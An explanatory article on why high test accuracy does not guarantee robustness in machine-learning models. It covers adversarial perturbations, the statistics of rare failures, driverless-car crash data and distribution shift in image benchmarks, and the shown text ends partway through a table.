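# Why high test accuracy does not imply robustness

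## What test accuracy measures and what robustness asks

Test accuracy is the most common measure of how well a machine-learning model works. Developers set aside part of their data before training, then measure how often the trained model answers correctly on that part. A robust model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change slightly, or when conditions are worse than they were in the test. High test accuracy does not guarantee robustness, because a model that answers nearly every test input correctly can still fail on inputs that a person could not tell apart from the test inputs.

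This became widely known after 2013, when, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, two research groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it. Deep neural networks that classified photographs well mislabelled altered copies that looked the same to people. Researchers have since published many defences, and stronger attacks have broken a good number of them.

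### Classifiers and test sets

A classifier is a model that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Training data are inputs together with their correct labels, and a training program adjusts the classifier until its answers match those labels. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook, points out that a program that memorised every training example would fit the data perfectly but might do no better than guessing on new inputs. Researchers therefore test the classifier on a test set of labelled examples held out from training.

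A test score is informative about other inputs only under an assumption about the input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs arise. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the training and test examples are all drawn independently from the same distribution. A classifier learns whatever correlations help it in training, whether or not they reflect causes. If the test inputs come from the same distribution, those correlations are just as strong in the test set, and the test score is a fair estimate of how the classifier will do on further draws. Sculley and colleagues call the assumption a cornerstone, but add that it often fails once a model is in use. They consider it broken beyond repair for generative AI, partly because a chatbot's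 earlier replies become part of its later inputs.

Nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs, for example, so testers use an empirical distribution, which gives equal weight to each input in the finite collection they gathered. Test accuracy is the probability that the model answers correctly on an input drawn from that distribution. The inputs the model receives in use have a different source, called the deployment distribution. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, define a model's correctness as its probability of being right on future data and treat the test score as a stand-in for it. They also warn that test data usually fail to represent future data fully.

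### The error set

Let E be a model's error set, which contains every possible input the model gets wrong, tested or not. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes this set by two quantities. The first is its probability μ(E), the chance that a random draw from the input distribution lands in E. The second is the average, over random inputs x, of d(x, E), the distance from x to the nearest error.

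Test accuracy estimates 1 − μ(E). The test error is the fraction of test inputs that the model gets wrong, and if the test inputs are fresh independent draws, its expected value is exactly μ(E). With 10,000 test inputs, the estimate will usually fall within one percentage point of the true value.

Each input contributed a single 1 or 0 to that calculation, regardless of its position. Moving E to another region of the input space, or breaking it into a million fragments, would not change the expected score as long as its total probability stayed the same. Princeton University's *Statistical Learning*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a made-up formula that predicts the weight of a town's residents from their height, exercise and diet. The formula could be badly wrong for every resident over seven feet tall and the average error would hardly change, because there are so few of them.

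### Distance, perturbations and adversarial examples

In software engineering, robustness is the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions", a standard definition that Zhang and colleagues quote. Research on classifiers mostly uses the term more narrowly, to mean that the model should still answer correctly after a change to the input that is too small to alter the correct answer. Researchers call such a change a perturbation and limit its size, measured by a chosen distance.

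The choice matters more than one might expect. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each picture as 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of 1,024 pixels. If these values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, one way to alter a picture is to add 8/255, about 0.03, to every value, which a viewer will hardly notice. Another is to turn a single black pixel white.

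The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one value, so the brightening has size 0.03 and the white pixel has size 1. The Euclidean distance, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 1.74 for the brightening and 1.73 for the white pixel. The two changes are almost the same size in L2, but the white pixel is 32 times as large in L∞.

Neither number measures how similar two images look to a person. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) write in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that a distance should ideally reflect perceived similarity, but that in practice researchers use standard formulas like these. In one of their examples, a network read a traffic light as green, then as red after one pixel changed. An L∞ limit of 8/255 on every value would have ruled out any large change to that pixel, so a model could pass a robustness check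 under that limit and still have this fault.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by searching for errors, so that the model gets it wrong. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers define "wrong" in three ways. The model's answer on the changed input counts as wrong if it differs from its answer on the original, from the correct answer to the original, or from the correct answer to the changed input. Only the third definition guarantees that the changed input lies in E. Suppose someone retouches a handwritten 3 until it really is an 8, and the model switches its answer from 3 to 8. The model is right, but the first two definitions would count its answer as wrong.

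The three definitions agree when the model answered the original correctly and the correct answer stays the same throughout the allowed distance. The second condition is a reasonable assumption for tiny changes to clear photographs. It is also convenient because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes, changed inputs usually have no labels, so the original's label has to be used.

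Diochnos and colleagues define a model's risk at radius r as the probability that the model makes an error somewhere within distance r of a random input. At r = 0, this is the ordinary error rate, or one minus the accuracy. Robustness tests use a larger radius. A model is locally robust at an input if its answer stays the same at every point within that radius.

Accuracy can fall a great deal as the radius of allowed perturbations widens. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly both unaltered and under every allowed perturbation. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares ordinary models with models built for robustness, reports results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 in any pixel value. One leading robust model classifies 93.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but its robust accuracy is 75.28%. So for about 18% of the pictures, the model classifies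 the original correctly but gets some slightly altered copy wrong. The best ordinary models classify about 99.4% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the robust model's test accuracy is also nearly six points lower than theirs.

### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how much accuracy and robustness can differ. A machine has two sensors, each with readings between 0 and 1, and all pairs of readings are equally likely. The input space is therefore a square with sides of length 1. The machine always works properly, so the correct answer is always "normal" and every alarm is an error.

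The "corner model" raises false alarms only in a small square in one corner, with sides of about 0.032 and an area of 0.001. The "stripe model" raises them in 100 vertical stripes, spaced 0.01 apart across the whole square. Each stripe is 0.00001 wide, so their total area is also 0.001.

| | Corner model | Stripe model |
|---|---|---|
| Error probability μ(E) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected errors in 10,000 random tests | 10 | 10 |
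| Average distance to the nearest error | about 0.72 | about 0.0025 |
| Inputs with no error within 0.005 | about 99.87% | none |

Both models have an expected accuracy of 99.9%, so no number of further random tests will separate their scores. Plotting the failed inputs would show that the corner model's failures are clustered together, while the stripe model's are scattered. Reporting only the accuracy leaves out this difference.

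The stripes are contrived, but much simpler classifiers can differ in the same way. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses tiny pictures that each contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical pictures and slightly darker in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can sort these pictures perfectly by adding up the pixel values, while a slightly more flexible, quadratic classifier can do so using the line's direction.

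In the four-pixel version of Fawzi and colleagues' example, the line stands out from its background by 1, and the shift in brightness is 0.05. The linear and quadratic classifiers both have an error probability of zero, but they differ in robustness. Darkening every pixel in a picture of a vertical line by 0.05, which is hardly visible, is enough to change the linear classifier's answer, while an attacker has to alter the line itself to change the quadratic classifier's. Fawzi and colleagues also remark that a classifier that gives every input the same label is useless even though its answer never changes.

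The corner model depends on having room to put errors far from most inputs. A square has plenty of room, but a space with many dimensions may have none. For one artificial dataset, Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a model gets even a small fixed share of inputs wrong, most inputs must lie close to an error, however the errors are arranged.

### Three ways a test misses errors

When a model with a high test score fails in use, the test may have gone wrong in any of three ways, each requiring a different remedy.

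The sample may be too small to include rare inputs. In the Princeton example, the test set is 40 people from a town of 31,000. Even if they are chosen at random, almost certainly none of them will be over seven feet tall. Very tall residents are a low-probability region, a set of inputs that random sampling seldom reaches. A model's behaviour there can remain unknown even when the sampling is done correctly, though a larger sample makes this less likely.

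Collecting more data in the same way does not correct bias, a systematic difference between the collected data and the inputs that arise in use. Princeton University cites heart-disease studies from the 1960s in which researchers recruited mainly men because they thought the disease mostly affected men. Their recommendations served women badly. Women are half the population, so the problem was not that they were rare, and recruiting ten times as many men would not have fixed it.

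Bias can also be harder to spot. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) examines published studies in microscopy and spectroscopy that reported accuracy near 100% on thousands to hundreds of thousands of measurements. Biomedical measurements often come in groups with a common origin, and those within a group tend to be similar. If a group is split between training and test data, the test is easier than a test on any new group would be. Because of this similarity, the number of measurements also overstates how much independent evidence there is.

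Finally, someone may search for errors instead of drawing inputs at random. Spam filters were an early case, with demonstrations dating from 2004. A sender can reword a message until it gets through, even if the final wording is rare. Huang and colleagues keep the term "adversarial example" for historical reasons but note that there may be no adversary, since engineers run the same searches to find faults.

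In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain that testing on randomly corrupted images measures the volume of the error set, while testing for adversarial examples checks whether any error lies in a small region around an image. In the stripe model, a random test hits a stripe about once in a thousand tries, but somebody who knows where the stripes are can reach one from any starting point by moving a sensor reading by 0.005 or less. Doing so would not show that the 99.9% accuracy figure was wrong.

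Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point was on, where one sphere was inside the other in 500 dimensions. They had defined the input distribution themselves, so they could sample from it exactly and as often as they liked, which ruled out biased data collection. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. They then started from random points on the inner sphere, which has radius 1, and searched along its surface for mistakes. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on the same sphere were 1.25 apart.

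## How many rare inputs a finite test set can reveal

A test can miss errors because it is too small. To isolate the effect of size, suppose the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use, which rules out sampling bias.

### The chance of missing a region

Take a low-probability region with total probability p. A single draw lands outside it with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the chance that all N of them land outside it is

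(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−Np),

where the approximation is close whenever p is small. With N = 10,000 and p = 0.00001, or one in 100,000, Np is 0.1 and the chance of missing the region is about 90%. The model could be wrong on every input in the region, and nine out of ten test sets of that size would contain no sign of it.

| Probability of the region | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it | Chance that 1 million tests all miss it |
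|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9% | 90% |

If a region of inputs has probability p, a tester needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of getting at least one input from it. For a probability of 0.00001, that is 300,000 draws. Drawing one such input may still not expose the problem. If the model already gets 500 of 10,000 test inputs wrong, one more error from the region raises the count to 501, which testers are unlikely to notice.

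### The rule of three

Now suppose that the model answers all N test inputs correctly. The error set has probability μ(E), so the chance of this happening is (1 − μ(E))^N. The larger μ(E) is, the more surprising a perfect score would be. Setting the chance at 5% gives the largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − μ(E))^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − μ(E)) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

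μ(E) ≈ 3/N

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − x) ≈ −x for small x. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If N tests produce no errors, the error rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests, the limit is 0.03%.

The confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true error rate were above 3/N, fewer than 5% of test sets of that size would produce no errors. This does not mean the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/N, because that probability also depends on how plausible different error rates were before the test.

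Gilmer and colleagues tested their sphere network on 20 million random points and found no errors, so by this rule its error rate was at most about 1.5 in ten million. The errors they later found by searching are consistent with that limit.

A single error in N tests raises the limit from 3/N to about 4.7/N. If the developers then correct the fault, the new model has a different set of errors, and they need fresh test inputs to establish its limit.

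Whether an upper limit on the error rate is low enough depends on how much people use the model. At a billion uses a day, an error rate of one in a million means 1,000 errors a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, a model must pass three million tests without an error. At the same confidence level, a perfect score on 10,000 tests is compatible with up to 300,000 errors a day. The same arithmetic applies to rare failures of language models.

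### Estimating what the sample left out

A related calculation estimates how much of the input distribution is absent from a sample. Sort the possible inputs into kinds, such as types of road scene, and let p_i be the probability of kind i. The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds that have not appeared in the sample, which is also the chance that the next draw will be of a new kind.

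A sample can be used to estimate the total probability of the kinds it doesn't contain. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of draws whose kind appears exactly once in the sample.

The last draw in a sample is the first of its kind only if no other draw is of the same kind. Any of the N draws could equally well have come last, so the share of one-off draws, meaning those whose kind appears only once in the sample, estimates the chance that a new draw brings a new kind. If p_i is the probability of drawing kind i, the expected missing mass after N draws is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^N over all kinds, and the expected share of one-off draws is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1). The two are almost equal because the extra factor of 1 − p_i is close to 1 for rare kinds, and common kinds add almost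 nothing to either sum.

Suppose that a few common kinds make up 99% of road scenes, and that 1,000 rare kinds, each with probability 0.00001, make up the other 1%. A test set of 10,000 scenes will contain about 100 rare scenes, belonging to about 95 of the rare kinds. About 90 of those kinds will appear exactly once. A tester who doesn't know how many kinds exist can divide 90 by 10,000 to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the kinds absent from the test set, at 0.9%. The true figure is also about 0.9%, because about 905 kinds are absent and each has probability 0.00001. So the test set has roughly the right proportion of rare scenes, but it covers fewer than a tenth of the rare kinds.

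A model may well handle a new kind of input correctly, so the missing mass is not an error rate. The estimate depends on how the tester sorts inputs into kinds. If every photograph counts as its own kind, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%.

### Testing software for very rare failures

Aerospace engineers encountered these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a control program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p. Its chance of failing at least once in t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

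Butler and Finelli's main example, from work at NASA, is a system whose probability of failing on a 10-hour mission must be no more than 10^−9. That means an average of about 10^10 hours before a failure. If the program receives ten inputs a second, it can fail on only about three inputs in 10^15. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers running several copies at once should expect to wait for the first failure.

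| Copies running | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. The rule of three requires even more testing, because 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement.

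The waiting time is this long partly because a flight-control program receives its inputs quickly. The same calculation gives 1.32 years for a system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it. Image classifiers can also process test inputs quickly, but, as Butler and Finelli point out, somebody has to check whether each answer is correct. For photographs, that often means paying people to label them.

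One proposed shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in 10^12. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so an input that one version fails on is more likely to make another fail. Measuring how often the versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

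### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also asked whether other kinds of evidence could make up for the shortage of tests. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it using the test results. If the observer initially favors no failure rate over another, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting another million.

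An observer who starts with more confidence will end with more, but little of it will come from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer watches a program run for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test.

Engineers in other fields can justify such initial confidence because they can build a structure to withstand much heavier loads than it will ever carry and expect it to cope with lighter ones. This reasoning does not carry over to software, which tends to fail on unforeseen combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress.

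A good track record helps a little. If a development method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes, the chance that the next project fails is still one in seven. A mathematical proof can be stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

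Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures are found first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix may also introduce a new fault.

Combining all this evidence justifies more confidence than any one part alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it came close to the levels that aircraft require. They suggested designing the wider system so that its safety does not depend on software that reliable. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time did not allow anyone to claim a failure probability below one in 10,000 per use for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

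Some complex software has nevertheless proved extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the US, which reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for their reliability came from operating many switches, so it was not available when the first ones went into service.

### Driverless cars

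Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous moments are so rare in driving that most of the data contain very little information about them. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

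Rare events also make training harder. If only one driving moment in a million is relevant to safety, the rest mostly add noise to the estimate of how to adjust the model. Liu and Feng show that, under a simplifying assumption, the variance of that estimate is at least a million times what it would be with the relevant moments alone. Those moments are hard to identify, and crashes alone are not enough, because the model also needs examples of crashes it avoided. Some methods create dangerous situations on purpose, which lets them reach rare events with far fewer samples.

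Much more mileage has become available since Liu and Feng wrote. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compared its crashes with those expected of human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. They had about three crashes involving a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

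Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it has to file with a federal regulator, and other researchers can download the data. The human injury figure includes an estimate, which could be wrong, of crashes that nobody reported to the police. Waymo made no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag went off, and those were also 82% less common. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers a smaller study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles.

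Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven relatively little, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo also says its cars have not driven far enough to make a separate claim about fatal crashes.

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). At around the same time, another appeared to try to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the company's driverless cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways from November 11 (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped all its freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo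 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

None of this contradicts the 82% figure, which covers a period ending in June and excludes freeways. A count of crashes would also exclude a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

Even on the streets the figure covers, a serious weakness could leave it almost unchanged. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles and always leads to an injury would add about 27 injury crashes over 271.3 million miles, making the reduction 80% instead of 82%. A situation that arises once in a billion miles would have a 76% chance of never occurring in that distance.

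The mileage is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same city streets. Rare situations count towards the overall crash rate in proportion to how often they arose, so the cars can be much safer overall and still handle some of those situations badly. The mileage doesn't show that they will cope with any particular unusual situation, or with roads and weather that are missing from the data.

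Waymo's average crash rate on city streets also combines many versions of the software, so it is less direct evidence about the latest one. KQED reports that Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones on May 18, and that restrictions and corrective actions followed. No one could tell from that crash rate whether the corrections had worked. Finding out took more driving near freeway construction, and in November three cars drove into another closure.

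## When test data differ from the inputs met in use

The calculations so far assumed that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs met in use. If the distributions differ, a larger test gives a more precise estimate of the error rate on the test distribution, which may differ from the error rate in use.

### How a dataset comes to have gaps

ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shows how sampling bias can arise. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, describe how its makers built it. They gathered candidate photographs through image searches on sites such as Flickr, which left out anything that people seldom photograph or upload. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the candidates that showed the class in question. Several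 workers saw each photograph, and the makers kept it only if a convincing majority had picked it. This removed mislabelled photographs, but it also removed correctly labelled ones that were hard to recognise.

Suppose a developer splits a collection like this at random into training and test data. Every photograph has the same chance of landing in the test set, so hard photographs will be about as scarce there as in the training set. The model trains on few of them, and its failures on them hardly affect the test score. Because both sets have the same shortage, comparing them will not reveal it.

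*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of models that answer questions about images, notes that most benchmarks use the same kind of data the models were trained on, such as everyday photographs with short English captions. In use, these models also receive medical images, charts and screenshots.

### Correcting the score by reweighting

A tester who knows how the two distributions differ can correct for the difference. Let p(x) be the density of the test distribution at input x, which describes how common inputs like x are in the test data, and let q(x) be the density of the deployment distribution. Let e(x) be 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Then

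error in use = ∫ e(x) q(x) dx = ∫ e(x) [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx.

The last expression is an average over the test distribution, so the tester can estimate it by multiplying each test error by q(x)/p(x) and averaging over all the test inputs. An error on a kind of input that is 50 times as common in use as in the test gets a weight of 50. The formula assumes that each input has the same correct answer in use as in the test.

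In a hypothetical case, a subgroup makes up 0.1% of the test data but 5% of the inputs in use. The model gets half of the subgroup's inputs wrong and 0.5% of all others.

| | Subgroup | Other inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test data | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Share of inputs in use | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| Weight, q/p | 50 | 0.95 | |
| Contribution to test error | 0.05% | 0.50% | 0.55% |
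| Contribution to error in use | 2.50% | 0.48% | 2.98% |

The error rate in use is more than five times the test error. A test set of 10,000 inputs will contain only about ten from the subgroup, and the model will get about five of those wrong, along with about 50 of the others. Reweighting counts each subgroup error 50 times and each other error 0.95 times, which gives the correct error rate in use, (5 × 50 + 50 × 0.95)/10,000, or 2.98%. But each subgroup error adds half a percentage point to the estimate, and the number of these errors will vary by chance, mostly between two and nine, so the estimate will mostly fall between 1.5% and 5%.

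The method becomes unreliable as p approaches zero. If the subgroup were one in 100,000 of the test data, its weight would be 5,000. About 90% of test sets would contain no example of it. For those, the corrected estimate would be about 0.48%, which is lower than the uncorrected figure in the table. If a test set contained one example and the model got it wrong, that error would add 50 percentage points to the estimate. The formula would still be right on average over many test sets, but no single test set would give a usable estimate. If p is zero and q is not, there are no test results from the subgroup to reweight.

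Developers can also misjudge which model is best when a group has very few examples. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), all but one of the datasets had only two examples of each minority group in the data used to choose a model. A long search through settings could find a model that got both right by luck. The chosen models did significantly worse on the test data than on the data used to choose them.

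### Subgroups that nobody recorded

Reweighting also requires someone to know that the subgroup exists. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied subgroups missing from a dataset's labels. One example was a neural network that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors usually insert to treat the condition.

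The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so doctors had already found and treated them. The model did worst on the patients without drains, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. A hospital using the model to find new cases would mostly need it to recognise pneumothorax in X-rays without drains.

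A smaller effect can still matter. A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of all fractures in its test set but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the lower figure reflects about four missed fractures, although Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant.

Specialists can list and label such groups in advance, but they may leave out an important one. Reviewing the model's errors works only if someone notices a pattern. A clustering program can instead group images that the network represents in similar ways. For pneumothorax, it produced a group with many errors, in which 17% of cases had drains, and a group with few errors, in which 84% did. On a collection of bone X-rays, it barely separated the known subgroups.

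*Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the groups on which medical models fail often do not match the information developers have about each image. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard check is still to compare results across recorded attributes, which misses unrecorded differences in the image signal. Clustering may miss them too, because training encourages a network to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the label.

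### Collecting the test set again

Researchers who try to copy a test distribution may still fail to match it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photographs uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers instructions close to the original ones. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who picked it as an example of its class was its selection frequency. The researchers then chose 10,000 photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set.

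"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on new photographs. On the new ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. On the new CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points, and the best model went from 98.4% to 95.5%.

Chance could not explain the drop in accuracy, because the sampling error on 10,000 photographs is at most about one point. Another possible explanation was that researchers, who had competed on the original test sets for almost a decade, might have tuned their models to those particular images. Such tuning should have made the newest models lose the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder because of small differences in how people had selected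 them.

To see how much the selection of images matters, researchers made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and removed wrongly labelled images from each.

| How they chose the photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
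| Ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding the early network AlexNet and a few models with similar accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues later found a flaw in the matching. With about ten workers per photograph, the measured selection frequency depended partly on luck. They compare the problem to having a pile of fair coins and a pile of coins that always land heads, and flipping every coin ten times. A few fair coins will also land heads all ten times and seem to match the rigged ones. Similarly, some of the many confusing photographs in the Flickr pool had measured frequencies above their true ones.

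When 40 new workers judged each photograph, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the supposedly matched ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this difference, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained. They model the matching procedure as reweighting, in which each Flickr photograph enters the new test set with a probability proportional to a ratio of two densities. Noise in the measurements was enough to distort this ratio.

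The correction weakens the case that the models would fail on a faithful copy of their test set. It also adds evidence that accuracy depends heavily on how people filter the images, since a difference of under five percentage points in selection frequency accounted for most of the drop in accuracy.

### Altering the images on purpose

Researchers can also create a known difference between the two distributions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind, they divided the sum of a model's error rates at the five levels by the same sum for AlexNet. The average of the 15 ratios is the model's mean corruption error, which is 100% for AlexNet.

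On undamaged photographs, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9%, against 43.5% for AlexNet, a reduction of 45%. On damaged photographs, it scored 76.7% on a measure that sets AlexNet's errors at 100%, so its errors were only about 23% lower. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much the damage raised each network's error rate, and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

ImageNet-C has since become a much weaker test of unfamiliar inputs, because models are now trained on images from across the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such training collection and easily found pictures with the same kinds of blur, noise and compression as ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C could therefore mean that a model copes well with new conditions, or just that it saw these distortions in training. The researchers designed six distortions that were unlikely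 to appear on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 models on them.

One large model classified 99.8% of the undistorted photographs correctly. On distorted photographs, its accuracy ranged from 24.6% when the researchers covered them with stickers to 88.2% when they changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. After further training on the same distortions, the model scored between 67.4% and 97.8%, so the distorted photographs still contained much of the information needed to classify them.

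People found these pictures hard as well. Li and colleagues ran 11,400 trials with 19 participants, and the best models matched or beat the best participants on most of the distortions. A few years earlier, people had done far better than models on unfamiliar distortions. A model's accuracy can therefore fall sharply even if the model is at least as robust as a person.

More recent models have different weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 freely downloadable models from four families, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on multiple-choice questions about images altered in 133 ways. On a test of general visual understanding, most of the mild changes lowered a model's accuracy by no more than one percentage point, but every model in the main comparison lost at least 26 points under its worst change, and the largest loss was 34 points.

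How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Severe darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, while a mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Resizing and warping caused the largest drops. Turning pictures upside down and inverting their colours also lowered accuracy a lot, but those results may overstate the problem, since either change can alter the correct answer to a question about position or colour.

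### Accuracy on the line

So far, the evidence might suggest that ordinary test accuracy says little about performance on different data. Theory alone gives only a loose limit. For a model f with accuracies acc_D(f) and acc_D′(f) on distributions D and D′,

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d can be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of inputs. In the subgroup example it is 4.9 percentage points, and the actual difference in accuracy is 2.4. When two distributions barely overlap, the limit is close to 100 points and rules out almost nothing.

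In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models of many designs, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on the usual test and on data from a different distribution. They plotted each model's two accuracies as a point, using a scale that stretches out values close to 0% and 100%. For many pairs of distributions, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line.

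| Usual test | Different data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
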